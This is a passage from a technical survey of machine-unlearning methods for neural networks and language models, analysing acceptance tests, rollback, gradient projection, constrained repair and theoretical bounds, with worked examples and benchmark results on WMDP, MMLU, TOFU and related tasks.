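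This procedure does accept or reject steps, but it rejects them for a different reason than the cycle does. Every accepted step lowers F. A rejected step may also have lowered F, but by much less than forecast. The cycle allows the retain loss to rise as long as it stays within the tolerance.

The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For every set T of possible models, it requires

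Pr[unlearned model in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in T] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are small, someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell which procedure produced them. To obtain the certificate, Guo and Cao calculate an upper bound D on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. They then add Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of at least

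D · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 4.8 times the distance bound D. In a model with a billion weights, the full noise vector would be about 150,000 times as long as D. Noise based on the same distance bound could therefore be tolerable in a small network but ruin a large one.

The certificate doesn't limit how much capability the model loses compared with the original, because a retrained model may itself be worse on some tasks. The noise is also added after the last accepted step, so the released model is not the one that passed the acceptance test. A developer who needs both guarantees has to test capability again after adding the noise.

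Guo and Cao bound the distance by

D ≤ √(2/μ) · (1 − η₁κμ/L)^(T/2) · √(F(w₀) − F(ŵ))

Here w₀ is the original model, ŵ the minimum of F, and T the number of steps. T should count only accepted steps, because the proof establishes progress only for those. The constant κ, at most 1, accounts for error in calculating the step and for the scaling of the radius cap. With η₁ = 0.1, ten accepted steps and the most favourable constants, κ = 1 and μ = L, the bound shrinks by 41%. If μ is a hundredth of L, it shrinks by only 0.5%. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the noise has to be set to match the bound.

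The constant μ comes from the most demanding assumption, that F curves upwards by at least μ in every direction throughout the region the steps cover. Trained networks don't naturally satisfy it. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, examined the Hessian of a small image classifier and found that many eigenvalues were zero, so the loss has no curvature in the corresponding directions. Earlier studies had found the same in other networks. The penalty on large weights can restore the missing curvature, but ŵ is then the minimum of the penalised loss, which may differ from the model that ordinary retraining produces.

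Bui and colleagues control the step length without rejecting updates by adding a cubic term, (M/3) · ‖p‖³, to the quadratic forecast of the loss. If the Hessian changes by at most 2M per unit of distance, the new forecast never lies below the true loss, so any step that lowers the forecast also lowers the loss. An acceptance test serves the same purpose when M is unknown. Bui and colleagues also note that earlier proofs for this family of methods, which use second derivatives to approximate retraining, covered only linear models with convex losses.

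Guo and Cao's experiments include nonlinear models, but only image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they deleted 8,000 images concentrated in particular classes from the training data of a three-layer network. The unlearned model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 3.2 points below a retrained model's. With an earlier certified method that takes a single large step, the gap was 9.3 points. The trust-region method took 158 seconds, compared with 48 for the single-step method. The two retrained models also differed by 1.6 points, which may explain part of the trust-region method's smaller gap.

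### Retention as a constraint

For language models, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, build the limit on damage into the problem itself:

minimise L_f(θ) subject to L_r(θ) ≤ ε

Here ε is a threshold on the retain loss, unrelated to the ε of the certificate. They suggest setting it to (1 + α) times the original model's retain loss, so α = 0.1 permits a rise of 10%.

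Their primal-dual method solves the problem through a weighted sum whose weight λ, the multiplier, changes during training. After a warm-up with λ fixed, each step makes two updates:

θ ← θ − a · ∇(L_f + λ · L_r)

λ ← max(0, λ + b · (L_r − ε))

The constants a and b are learning rates. The multiplier rises while the retain loss exceeds ε, which gives retention more weight in later updates, and falls while the loss is below ε. If the multiplier reaches zero, the retain loss has no effect on the update, so updates aren't used to lower a loss that is already low enough.

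The method never rejects an update, so any damage stays in the model until later updates repair it. A rollback would remove it at once. In the two-weight example, the retain loss stops rising only when λ reaches 1. Suppose that λ is 0.4, b is 0.1 and the retain loss is 0.3 above the threshold. Each update adds at least 0.03 to λ, so the retain loss may keep rising for up to 20 more updates. The algorithm measures L_r on one small batch at a time and returns its last model without a final check against ε.

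The primal-dual method, however, can pass through models that break the limit, so it may reach a good model that the cycle would miss by rejecting those intermediate models. A developer could use it to propose candidates and then use an acceptance test to decide which to keep.

The theoretical justification for using the weighted sum is strong duality, which means that, with the right λ, the sum has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Strong duality holds if both losses are convex functions of the model's outputs, the set of available models is convex, and at least one model in the set has a constrained loss strictly below the threshold. The original model meets the last condition whenever α is positive. A neural network's losses are not convex in its weights, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that strong duality may fail in that case.

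Minimizing a weighted sum of forget and retain loss can miss the best permitted model. Suppose model A has a forget loss of 0 and a retain loss of 2, B has 1.5 and 1, and C has 2 and 0. If retain loss may not exceed ε = 1, B is the best permitted model because it has a lower forget loss than C. But no weight λ on retain loss selects B, since A has a lower sum than B whenever λ is below 1.5, and C has a lower sum than B whenever λ is above 0.5.

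Results on language models varied. When Entesari and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, utility rose from 0.63 to 0.73. On Gemma 7B it fell from 0.64 to 0.60. On the news articles in MUSE, Llama 2 7B's score for knowledge of retained articles, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.40. All four rival methods preserved more of this knowledge. Keeping average prediction loss within a limit does not guarantee a minimum for this score.

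### Why removing the conflict protects retention only to first order

Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU) changes the direction of the update instead of the weight on retention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, take the gradient g_u of the forget objective and the gradient g_r of the retain loss. Training moves against g_u, so a negative dot product g_u · g_r means that the update would raise the retain loss. In that case GRU removes the conflicting part, as Xiao and colleagues' projection does:

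g̃ = g_u − (g_u · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

In the earlier two-weight example, g_u = (−3, −1) and g_r = (1, 2), so g̃ = (−2, 1), which is at right angles to g_r. This slows forgetting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the forget-set loss rises by 0.5 instead of 1.0.

A Taylor expansion of the retain loss R shows how far the protection goes. With learning rate a,

R(θ − a · g̃) = R(θ) − a · (g_r · g̃) + (a²/2) · g̃ᵀHg̃ + higher-order terms

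The projection makes the middle term zero, or leaves it negative if there was no conflict. It does not control the term with the Hessian H, which is positive wherever the retain loss curves upwards along the step. If the curvature is 2 in every direction, the step (0.4, −0.2) raises the retain loss by 0.2, although the first-order forecast is zero. Half the step raises it by 0.05. Ten steps of a tenth of the length, each with a freshly calculated gradient, raise it by about 0.02 in total. Short steps reduce the damage, but how short they must be depends on the curvature. The direct way to find out is to measure the updated model, so a projected update still needs an acceptance test. Propose-Then-Project Unlearning includes this measurement.

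The projection is least effective at the start of unlearning. At an exact minimum of the retain loss, g_r is zero, so there is no conflict to remove and all of the damage is second-order. Close to the minimum, a gradient estimated from a small batch may be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues average the retain gradient over recent batches and clip updates that are too long. Both precautions reduce the error, but neither involves checking the updated model.

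Their theorem on retention compares two updates from the same model. The GRU update leaves the retain loss no higher than the ordinary update would, provided that the learning rate is at most 2/L and the retain loss curves enough along the ordinary update. Roughly, that curvature must be at least sin²φ times its greatest possible value, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. In the example, sin²φ is one half. A network with many flat directions may not meet the curvature condition, but very short steps don't need it when the gradients conflict. Either way, the retain loss may still end up higher than before the update.

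A second theorem, on forgetting, assumes that the forget loss has a lower bound, which excludes plain gradient ascent. It concludes that GRU either reaches a local minimum of that loss or stops where the forget and retain gradients point in exactly opposite directions. At such a point, any small update that improves forgetting worsens retention, to first order. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a new batch and continuing, which makes sense if the gradients were opposed only on that batch. If they are also opposed over the full data, further forgetting will reduce retention even when the gradients on a new batch are not opposed.

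In experiments on language models, GRU reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Wang and colleagues applied NPO with a retain loss to Zephyr-7B on the WMDP questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 47.2% without GRU and to 50.3% with it, while forgetting was about the same. When they used NPO alone, accuracy fell to 30.3% without GRU and to 37.0% with it.

### A lower bound on the cost of forgetting

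If every method does some damage, the cause may be the problem itself rather than the methods. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* They score target knowledge and retained knowledge separately, for example by the average log-probability of correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when the target score falls by at least γ, the drop needed to reach a chosen threshold.

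If fine-tuning introduced the knowledge to be removed, the model from before fine-tuning may already meet the forgetting criterion. Restoring that model then achieves the goal with no loss in retention. But Chew and colleagues measure this loss against the earlier model itself, so they don't count what else the model learned during the same fine-tuning. A test that uses the fine-tuned model as its reference could therefore reject the restored model.

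For knowledge from pretraining, there is no such model to return to. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about models near the original weights:

- the target score changes by at most K per unit of distance;
- the gradient of the retained score at the original weights has a length of at most h;
- any step of length d leaves the retained score at least μd²/2 below its straight-line forecast.

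Lowering the target score by γ requires a move of at least γ/K. A move of length d can improve the retained score by at most hd to first order, and the penalty is at least μd²/2, so the net cost is at least μd²/2 − hd. If h is smaller than μγ/(2K), this expression is positive at d = γ/K and grows from there. Hence

retention cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − hγ/K > 0

The bound applies to the final weights however they were reached, so it holds equally for the cycle, the primal-dual method and GRU. It also explains a possible outcome of the worked example. With K = 1, μ = 8 and h = 0, the minimum damage is 4γ², the same formula as in that example. Under a tolerance of 0.01, no nearby model could then lower the target score by more than 0.05, whatever the direction or length of the steps. Partial forgetting can do much less damage, since halving the reduction in the target score cuts the minimum damage to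 a quarter.

The result depends most on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. They describe their result as conditional and local. The assumption requires damage in every direction, much like the curvature that Guo and Cao assume, and the flat directions that Bui and colleagues found are evidence against both. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, even have directions in which the output doesn't change at all. In an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, multiplying the value weights by 1.01 and dividing the output weights by 1.01 leaves every output the same. With h = 0, the assumption would wrongly require this change to lower the retained score. A weaker assumption, that every direction which removes the target knowledge also does damage, would be closer to what needs proving and might still produce a positive bound.

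The second assumption is that the original model is nearly optimal on retained knowledge. Chew and colleagues' own experiments on models that process both images and text give some reason to doubt this. They applied SCRUB, which trains a model to differ from a frozen copy on the forget set and to match it on the retain set, to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's score for written answers to text-only questions about retained subjects rose from 59 to 74. On multiple-choice questions with images, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 3.1% for the targets but only from 86.7% to 84.1% for retained subjects. Forgetting was incomplete, as the model still answered 41.2% of the text-only multiple-choice questions about the targets correctly. These results suggest that the unavoidable loss of retained knowledge can be small for some kinds of forgetting, but they don't refute the bound, which uses smooth scores and covers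 only a neighbourhood of the original weights.

If the bound exceeds the tolerance, no series of accepted updates within the neighbourhood can reach the target, so the cycle should stop short of it. A bound below the tolerance doesn't guarantee that a suitable model exists, or that the cycle would find it. When a cycle stalls, its owner therefore can't tell from the rejections alone whether the target is out of reach.

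## An experiment with the full cycle: Propose-Then-Project Unlearning

Propose-Then-Project Unlearning (PTP-U), which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on the cycle of proposal, test and rollback in language models. It runs the cycle in two stages. Stage I makes the model forget, and Stage II repairs the resulting damage while checking that the forgotten knowledge does not return.

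### Recoverable drift

The method is based on the idea that unlearning changes a model more than it has to. Chen and colleagues call a change "recoverable drift" if a later repair can reverse it without bringing back the unwanted knowledge. To look for such changes, they saved checkpoints during runs of several unlearning methods, copied each checkpoint, and trained the copy back towards the original model. They did not use the repaired copies in the rest of the run, so every checkpoint had a repaired and an unrepaired version.

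For each pair, they compared forgetting, retained performance and the displacement of the model's activations. They measured displacement only in directions to which retained text is sensitive, as a percentage of the original activations' size. Repair generally reduced the displacement and left forgetting largely unchanged. The improvement in retained performance varied by method, so bringing the activations closer to their original values does not guarantee better answers.

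Earlier work also repairs models after unlearning. *FUPareto* (2026) does this in federated learning, where several participants train one model without pooling their data. After removing one participant's influence, it trains the model for the others and constrains the distance from the original weights to keep the model from reverting. PTP-U instead moves the model's outputs back towards those of the original model and uses measured forgetting scores to prevent a full return.

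### What counts as forgotten

PTP-U needs a forgetting score for each fact it targets. The score compares two queries: the target query q, which asks for the fact, and a matched contrastive query q̄, which leaves out the relation in question. For a chemist born in Lyon, q might ask for her birthplace and q̄ might mention her without asking for it. The score is

S(θ) = average of [ ℓ_θ(a|q) − ℓ_θ(a|q̄) ]

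where ℓ_θ(a|q) is the log-probability of the answer a after the query q, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The average runs over several phrasings of the queries and several versions of the answer. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the answer's probability that has nothing to do with the relation, such as how common the word "Lyon" is.

Before any update, the program sets each fact's threshold at log 2 (about 0.69) below the original model's score. To reach it, the answer's probability after the target query, relative to its probability after the contrastive query, must halve per token. If the probability after the contrastive query stays the same, the probability of a one-token answer must fall from, for example, 0.8 to 0.4, and a ten-token answer must become about 1,000 times less probable as a whole.

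A model can therefore meet the threshold without losing the fact. At 0.4, the correct token may still be the most likely one. A model can also pass with no change in its response to the target query if the answer becomes twice as probable after the contrastive query. Because the score averages over phrasings, a large drop on one phrasing can make up for no drop on another. Each fact has its own threshold, however, so extra forgetting of one fact can't compensate for too little forgetting of another.

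### Stage I: forgetting by small edits

In Stage I, the program edits the weights along a few directions derived from the gradients of the target knowledge. Before each edit, it makes a linear forecast of the change in every forgetting score and a quadratic forecast of drift from the original model on a fixed set of non-target text. The curvature in the quadratic forecast comes from an estimate of the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to weight changes in each direction.

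The program then looks for the edit z that achieves the required forgetting with the least forecast drift:

minimise g · z + ½ · zᵀHz subject to Jz ≤ −r

Here g and H are the gradient and estimated curvature of drift, J holds the rates at which the scores change, and r is the reduction required in each score.

Suppose an edit can move the model in two directions, and one unit along either lowers a score by 1. The curvature of drift is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Drift is at its minimum at the original model, so g is zero. To lower the score by 0.25, the best edit moves 0.05 in the first direction and 0.20 in the second, with a forecast drift of 0.025. Moving 0.125 in each direction would lower the score by the same amount, but with a forecast drift of 0.039.

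Chen and colleagues cap r at 0.25 per round because the forecasts are accurate only near the current weights. A fact that needs a total reduction of 0.69 therefore takes about three rounds if each edit achieves exactly its target reduction. Within a round, the program edits the attention weights first. This changes the input to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so the program recalculates its forecasts before editing those layers.

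The program then measures each candidate edit on the actual model. If the effect differs greatly from the forecast, or if the edit breaks a forgetting constraint that the model had already met, the program rejects it, lowers the target reduction and solves the problem again. The comparison with the forecast resembles the trust-region ratio. However, the stated conditions for rejection do not include a limit on drift or lost capability, so an edit that does a lot of damage can still pass, even though drift influences which edits the program proposes. Stage I ends when every fact meets its threshold.

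### Stage II: repair under a forgetting constraint

Stage II trains the model on the fixed non-target text to match a mixture of its own current probabilities and the original model's, at first in equal shares. If the original gives some token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.2, the target is 0.4. During this training, a multiplier adjusts the weight on the forgetting constraints, much as in Entesari and colleagues' primal-dual method. The program accepts the resulting candidate only if

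- every forgetting score is still at or below its threshold, and
- drift from the original model is lower than it was before the update.

Otherwise it restores the previous weights and tries a smaller repair. It stops when the computing budget runs out or it finds no further candidate that passes, then returns the last accepted model.

PTP-U reverses the roles in the general scheme, which limits damage and tries to increase forgetting. Here the limit applies to forgetting, and each accepted update has to reduce the damage. But PTP-U sets no tolerance for the final loss, so an owner who will accept a drop of at most two points on MMLU would need to add a test for it.

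Neither acceptance test uses MMLU. Chen and colleagues measure it afterwards, so the MMLU results show how well a limit on drift protects general knowledge. Drift is a fairly weak test here because it is measured on the same fixed text that supplies the training target. A model could learn to imitate the original model on that text without recovering as much elsewhere.

The drift measure also counts every departure from the reference as damage. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, show why this can be wrong when a model is meant to learn something new. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for ten ordinary learning steps and found that its divergence from the earlier model on retained text rose, although nothing had gone wrong. Penalizing that divergence worked against the new learning. This is less of a problem for PTP-U, since unlearning isn't meant to teach the model anything,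 but it would matter if a developer ran the cycle on a model that had gained new skills since the reference was saved.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues tested PTP-U on RWKU and WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and on the books task of MUSE with Llama 2 7B. The eight baselines included RMU and a version of NPO with a KL term that keeps outputs on retained text close to the original. ALTER trains a small adapter and uses the model's uncertainty about each token to guide forgetting. Attention-Smoothing Unlearning (ASU) flattens the model's attention so that the model draws less on specific associations. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy on WMDP and MMLU after unlearning.

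| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.74 | 47.35 | 60.05 | 68.37 |
| RMU | 32.52 | 32.75 | 32.64 | 53.43 |
| NPO + KL term | 38.38 | 35.32 | 36.85 | 58.37 |
| ASU | 27.45 | 32.48 | 29.97 | 57.74 |
| ALTER | 29.69 | 31.77 | 30.73 | 61.60 |
| PTP-U | 28.14 | 29.84 | 28.99 | 63.80 |

PTP-U had the lowest WMDP average and the highest MMLU score after unlearning. It still lost 4.6 points on MMLU, but NPO lost 10.0 and RMU lost 14.9. On Qwen3-14B, PTP-U reduced WMDP accuracy to 30.14% and 31.23% and lost 6.9 points on MMLU, again the smallest loss among the methods tested.

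The results on RWKU were more mixed. ASU suppressed more knowledge on direct questions, with a word-overlap score of 10.62 to PTP-U's 13.08, but it let more of the target knowledge return under adversarial prompts, scoring 26.80 to PTP-U's 15.20. On the MUSE books task, PTP-U reproduced less of the text than any competing method and lost 3.1 points on MMLU. But MMLU does not capture fluency, and GPT-4o's rating of PTP-U's fluency fell from 4.03 to 3.34.

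A separate test on TOFU measured how well the model kept knowledge related to what it had unlearned. After unlearning a tenth of the invented authors, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of questions about real authors correctly with PTP-U and 59% with RMU. The test did not cover the remaining invented authors, who are closer to the target than real authors because the model learned about them from the same kind of text. For WMDP, the main text gives only the overall MMLU score, not separate results for virology or computer security, where earlier methods did the most damage.

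The paper also claims that PTP-U does better than other methods at equal forgetting, which would be a fairer comparison, and that it then keeps 93.32% to 95.86% of the original utility. These percentages exactly match its ordinary MMLU scores on WMDP and RWKU divided by the original score of 68.37, so they probably don't come from a separate matched experiment. The main text also doesn't give the other methods' scores at equal forgetting. This matters little on WMDP, where PTP-U forgot more on average and retained more than the other methods.

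### Whether the baselines were strong

A more serious problem is that RMU does much better in some other studies. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, also applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell to 32.9% on biosecurity and 25.9% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, report accuracies of 38.8% on biosecurity and 25.1% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell from 63.4% to 59.6%.

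The different starting scores suggest that the three studies used different versions of the model or asked the questions differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. Even so, in Ataee and Triantafillou's study, RMU produced about as much forgetting on average as PTP-U did, and it lowered the MMLU score by 2.0 points, compared with 4.6 for PTP-U. In the PTP-U paper's own comparison, RMU lowered the score by almost 15 points.

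Results can also be much worse. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), removing biosecurity knowledge with either RMU or NPO reduced MMLU from 57.7% to about 23%, which is below chance. Because the baselines' results vary this much, the fact that PTP-U beat them in a single paper is weak evidence that it is the better method.

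Tuning probably explains part of the variation. *Forget What Comes Next* warns that unlearning results depend strongly on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and that the rule for selecting a checkpoint can change the ranking of methods. Chen and colleagues chose three of PTP-U's settings, including the cap on r, after a sweep that measured WMDP and MMLU, and the main results use the chosen configuration's scores from that sweep. This gives PTP-U an advantage unless the other methods received similar tuning on the same tests. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment.

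### What each part contributes

Comparisons between versions of PTP-U avoid the problem of weak baselines. Chen and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full PTP-U | 28.99 | 63.80 |
| Without Stage I | 34.31 | 60.26 |
| Without Stage II | 29.23 | 57.92 |
| Stage II without the forgetting constraint | 44.62 | 64.84 |
| Stage II aiming straight for the original outputs | 29.81 | 60.72 |

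Stage I alone lowered MMLU from 68.37% to 57.92%. Stage II then regained 5.88 of the 10.45 points lost, while the WMDP average hardly changed. This is good evidence for recoverable drift, since more than half of the MMLU loss was unnecessary for the forgetting that WMDP measures. The initial drop also shows that the checks in Stage I did not prevent substantial damage.

Without the forgetting constraint, Stage II raised MMLU by only one further point, but the WMDP average rose by nearly 16 points, which undid half of the forgetting. Training on harmless text to imitate the original model was enough to bring back much of the hazardous knowledge. Measuring only general capability would have shown only the slight improvement in MMLU.

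Using a mixture as the target also helped. When the program targeted the original model's probabilities directly, it kept the forgetting constraints, but the final MMLU score was three points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the mixture tends to keep each update close to the current model.

Recalculating the forecasts within a round also improved both scores. When Stage I edited attention and then the feed-forward layers using the old forecasts, the WMDP average was 32.13% and the MMLU score was 61.76%. With fresh forecasts, they were 28.99% and 63.80%. The comparison supports measuring again after each partial change, though it concerns how the program builds its proposals, not how it decides whether to accept them.

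None of these experiments isolates the effect of rejecting updates. Removing the forgetting constraint appears to take it out of both the training objective and the acceptance test, so the 16-point difference could come from either change. The multiplier might already have kept almost every candidate within the thresholds. The main text does not report how many candidates failed in either stage, and if none did, rollback contributed nothing to the result.

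A direct experiment would use the same proposals and training objective but accept every update. Comparing the final models would show what the tests and rollbacks add. The main text doesn't include this comparison. It also leaves the complete update, rollback and stopping rules to an appendix, and doesn't specify how far an edit's effect must differ from the forecast before the program rejects it.

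### Relearning after the repair

Chen and colleagues also tested whether further training on harmless text would restore the removed knowledge. After 32 steps, full PTP-U kept a forgetting quality of 70.23%, compared with 62.33% for RMU, 48.42% for PTP-U without the forgetting constraint, and 17.17% for ASU. This percentage is a different measure from the p-value that TOFU calls forget quality.

Part of the 22-point gap between the two versions of PTP-U may have existed before any further training, because the unconstrained version already scored higher on WMDP. The gap therefore does not necessarily show that the constraint slowed relearning. The choice of training text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten examples triggers recovery even when its topic is unrelated, and the main text of the PTP-U paper does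 not describe the text used for relearning.

ASU's result shows that an acceptance test can miss how easily a model relearns what it was trained to forget. ASU's average accuracy on WMDP was within one point of PTP-U's, so a test based on that score alone would have rated the two models nearly equal. After a few dozen steps of training, they differed by 53 points on forgetting quality. PTP-U's acceptance test doesn't include relearning either. Its thresholds apply to sampled queries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still be able to retrieve the knowledge in ways those queries don't reveal.

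### Time and memory

On Llama-3.1-8B, PTP-U took 35.5 minutes and used up to 42.7 GB of memory across the graphics processors. NPO with a KL term took 17.3 minutes and used 23.1 GB, and RMU took 24.9 minutes and used 38.0 GB. ALTER, the fastest method that changed the weights, took 9.2 minutes and used 18.3 GB. After unlearning with PTP-U, the model answered queries as quickly as it did after NPO or RMU, because PTP-U's edits become part of the ordinary weights.

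Nearly all of the extra time went into Stage I, which took 31.8 minutes. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to estimating the curvature, recalculating the forecasts and measuring candidates on the actual model, but they don't give separate times for these tasks. Stage II took only 3.7 minutes to regain 5.88 points on MMLU. A constrained repair is therefore a quick step to try after other unlearning methods, including NPO, which could run twice in the time PTP-U takes to run once.

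## Experiments with simpler tests and saved checkpoints

Most related experiments use only part of the cycle. In some, researchers test the model between rounds of unlearning and use the result to set the step size, drop examples or unfreeze more layers. In others, they save a checkpoint after each epoch (one pass through the training examples) and choose among the checkpoints at the end. None of these methods combines a fixed limit on total damage with a return to the last accepted model after a failure, so they provide only indirect evidence about the full cycle.

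### Subtracting and adding adapters by rule

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, unlearn by adding and subtracting adapters. They first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour, which strengthens that behaviour, and then subtract a multiple of it from the model's weights. Each iteration after that has two steps. They train an adapter on the retain set and add it, then train a new forget adapter on the updated model and subtract it. After t iterations the weights are

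θ_t = θ₀ − μ₀F₀ + Σ (λ_i · R_i − μ_i · F_i), summed over i from 1 to t

where F and R are the forget and retain adapters, and μ and λ set how much of each to use.

The model itself generates the forget examples. A search program looks for prompts whose answers are close to the target and different from each other. For removing coding ability, the search collected 1,009 distinct programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the dataset that supplied the prompts.

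The acceptance test is in the choice of μ and λ. Let s be the forget score, which should fall, and u the retained score, which should stay high. A value of μ is acceptable if the subtraction meets at least one of two conditions:

- s falls to a tenth of its previous value or less;
- s falls by more than u does.

The value of λ must then restore u to at least 95% of its level at the start of the iteration. If a value fails, the researchers can try another with the same adapter without new training.

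Neither condition on μ limits the damage to retained performance. Suppose a subtraction lowers the forget score from 0.80 to 0.05 and the retained score from 0.7 to 0.2. It meets both conditions, because the forget score drops by more than 90% and its fall of 0.75 exceeds the retained score's loss of 0.5. If the forget score had instead fallen from 0.40 to 0.03, the loss would have exceeded the gain, but the subtraction would still have passed on the first condition alone. The second condition also requires the two scores to be on comparable scales. In the experiment on toxic language, the retained score is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and there is no natural way to weigh a change in perplexity against a change in toxicity.

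The 95% rule lets losses add up, as does any comparison with the last accepted model. Five iterations that each keep exactly 95% of the score leave 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the original. That figure holds only if each iteration starts from a model in good condition. As Xie and colleagues describe the procedure, each iteration starts right after a subtraction, and recovering 95% of an already damaged score is easy. Each iteration also ends with a subtraction, which the rule does not cover.

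The published scores fit the looser reading. When removing coding ability from Llama-3-8B, the researchers used math word problems as the retain set. The first subtraction reduced accuracy on these problems from 74.4% to 59.6%. The addition raised it to 68.2%, only 92% of the original score, and the last subtraction lowered it to 65.1%. Meanwhile, the share of programming problems solved fell from 65.9% to 0.3%.

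In a longer run, the aim was to stop the model from recognising the names of people in a text while it continued to recognise organisations, concepts, locations and dates. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right. The last column is the average score for the four retained types.

| Step | F1, people | F1, retained types |
|---|---|---|
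| Original model | 0.537 | 0.464 |
| First subtraction | 0.247 | 0.280 |
| First addition | 0.478 | 0.454 |
| Second subtraction | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Second addition | 0.318 | 0.404 |
| Third subtraction | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Third addition | 0.321 | 0.513 |
| Fourth subtraction | 0.143 | 0.493 |

The final model recognised the retained types slightly better than the original did, and its score for people was 73% lower. But every addition restored part of the target ability. The third addition raised the score for people tenfold, even though its adapter had trained only on the other four types. Propose-Then-Project Unlearning showed the same effect when Chen and colleagues removed its forgetting constraint. The rule for λ has no such constraint, so each addition can undo much of the subtraction before it.

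In all three tasks on Llama-3-8B, the model after the last step was better on both forgetting and retention than the model after the first subtraction. For toxic language, a single subtraction lowered the toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.73 to 0.34 and raised perplexity from 7.21 to 7.81. The full procedure lowered the score to 0.30, with a perplexity of 7.55. These results support continuing after the first step, but they don't isolate the effect of the rules, because the later steps also include training on retained data, which the single subtraction lacks. In the coding experiment, the retain set was the training half of the collection of word problems that also supplied the test, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

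Xie and colleagues also compared forgetting targets of 90% and 60% for each subtraction in the coding task. The lower target required more iterations and ended with about the same forgetting and the same accuracy in mathematics. Gentler steps therefore did not preserve more capability here, though starting with too small a step did no lasting harm. The researchers acknowledge that, even with the rules, they had to find the weights by trial and error over several runs.

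### Dropping the examples that the model has forgotten

A test can also decide which examples remain in the forget set, as in Iterative Contrastive Unlearning, an older method. *Learn while Unlearn* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The method runs gradient ascent on the passages to be forgotten. At the same time, it trains the model on the most similar passage it can find for each one and keeps the model's output on those passages close to the original model's.

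After each epoch, the program gives the model the first 50 tokens of every forget passage and compares the continuation with the real text. It counts a passage as forgotten if

BERTScore < 0.3 and BLEU < 0.01

BLEU measures how many word sequences the two texts share, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. The program leaves forgotten passages out of later epochs and keeps training on the rest. It never restores earlier weights and has no rule for returning a passage to training if the model relearns it.

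Without this rule, gradient ascent would keep updating the model on passages it has already forgotten. NPO shrinks these updates gradually, whereas dropping a passage stops them all at once, but only after a test of what the model writes.

A separate rule ends the run when the average extraction likelihood falls below 4.99% and the average memorisation accuracy falls below 59.94%. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the real text appears in the model's continuations, in sequences of ten tokens. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Both thresholds concern forgetting, so retained capability does not affect either decision.

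Each run targeted 128 passages, and the results are averages of five runs. For the largest model:

| Method | Extraction likelihood | Accuracy on nine tasks | Perplexity on general text | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7% | 52.4% | 12.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.4% | 34.0% | 4,926 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 3.4% | 51.3% | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| Iterative Contrastive Unlearning | 4.5% | 52.1% | 13.1 | 32.6 |

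The method preserved more than the competing methods did, but it took about five times as many epochs. Tang and colleagues removed each of the two retention losses in turn and found that both helped. Their comparison of components did not include a version that kept every passage until the end, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from dropping passages.

The final scores suggest that many passages never met the criterion, or met it only temporarily. The largest model's average BERTScore after unlearning was 0.527. Since the score cannot exceed 1, at least 32% of the passages must have scored above the 0.3 threshold, assuming that the rule and the results use the same scale. The run stopped anyway because its stopping rule depends on averages of other measures.

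Tang and colleagues followed one passage, an advertisement for a technology conference in 2016, through a run. After five epochs, the model still completed the text word for word. After nine, it gave a different date and city but still named the event, and the name disappeared only later. Stopping every run after five epochs would have left this passage memorized, while other passages might already have needed no further training.

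### Widening the set of edited layers

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use a test of forgetting to decide how much of the network to edit. They begin with a few layers and freeze the others. After a round of unlearning, they measure how much of the forget set the model still reproduces. If it reproduces too much, they unfreeze one more layer and run another round. They give a score of 0.05 for word-for-word memorisation as an example threshold.

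The order of the layers comes from a ratio that the program calculates once, on the original model:

Sig(ℓ) = ‖gradient of the forget loss in layer ℓ‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss in layer ℓ‖ + ε)

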